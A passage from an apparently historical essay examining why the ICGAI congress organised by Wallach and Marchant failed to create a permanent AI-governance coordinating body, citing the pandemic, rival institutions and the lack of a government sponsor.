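Wallach was the natural candidate, but he was increasingly busy with international governance. In May 2020 he said he had taken half a dozen flights to prepare for the congress in the weeks before the pandemic stopped travel, and had been visiting China about every two months. Rossi, Russell, Marchant and Roscoe had also lent their names to BGI4AI. The congress had a host city and a list of partners, while the proposal for research centres had neither.

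Governance work accompanied the original project from the start and did not simply displace it. Marchant had been a co-chair from the beginning, and BGI4AI began in the same season as the first workshop. Wallach also continued some work in machine ethics, publishing a chapter on virtue with Vallor in 2020. Other participants could have organised a centre while he planned the congress. But he had been the main person trying to connect the two groups, so losing his time to flights and planning meetings probably mattered more than losing anyone else's would have.

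### Why the congress produced no permanent body

The pandemic seriously damaged the congress. Wallach believed it had been gaining momentum and that many undecided leaders would have agreed to come at the last minute. If several hundred people had met in Prague, some of them might have agreed to pay for a small secretariat. Two online sessions gave them much less opportunity to bargain or get to know each other.

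The organisers had missed their first deadline before the pandemic began, and other groups started institutions during it. Canada, France and several other governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020. Clark called the congress a "virtually all-volunteer" effort, which may help explain why it could not recover as easily. A better-funded organisation could have kept paid staff working on the proposals until people could travel again.

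Wallach and Marchant had foreseen competition from other organisations. They warned in the final report that existing bodies would refuse to join discussions if they thought a coordinator would take over their ideas and authority. By 2020 the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 had all begun work on governing AI. Wallach said that government leaders, and to some extent companies, had started organising separately, so the congress had to concentrate more on bringing in everyone else. He added that some companies were happy to obstruct governance as much as they could.

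At the webinar in May 2020, Zoe Stanley-Lockman asked how new international efforts could avoid "turf wars" with existing organisations. Wallach answered that the organisers mainly wanted these organisations to be aware of each other's work, and that he saw himself as a facilitator. Ten months later, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, the acting head of the UN technology envoy's office, opened the first online session with a friendly speech that presented the UN's own plan. She said she remained convinced that many of the important discussions belonged at the UN.

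This is some evidence that the field had little room for another coordinator, but not that rivals sabotaged the proposed body. UN Global Pulse had hosted the first planning meeting, the IEEE was a partner, and staff from Microsoft and Google attended expert workshops. Wallach and Marchant had predicted rivalry, but neither has named an organisation that stayed away because of it. The UN may have been better placed to do the work, and Wallach himself called it the right place for such a body.

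The conveners and partners that ICGAI lists for the congress include the City of Prague, the IEEE, the accounting firm PwC, universities and the Hastings Center, but no national government. Wallach said American officials had been considering attending but had not committed. He said the UN could not give the project a "flat endorsement", although some of its senior people planned to take part as individuals.

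A national sponsor could have paid for a secretariat and persuaded other governments to answer its letters. Wallach said in 2020 that neither the leading nations nor the companies wanted an international mechanism with much enforcement power. That cannot fully explain the lack of a sponsor, because a GCC would have had little such power. Governments may also have seen little reason to support a committee that could neither compel anyone nor offer them much money or influence. This is a guess, since no government has given it as a reason.

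A government sponsor was not strictly necessary, since the Partnership on AI had begun with support from companies. But those companies had a direct interest in shaping the rules for their own products, and no sponsor had as obvious a reason to fund a body that would coordinate everyone. Wallach and Marchant did not insist on a permanent committee either. In 2018 they wrote that whether a GCC was ever created mattered less than whether the idea helped people think creatively about governance.
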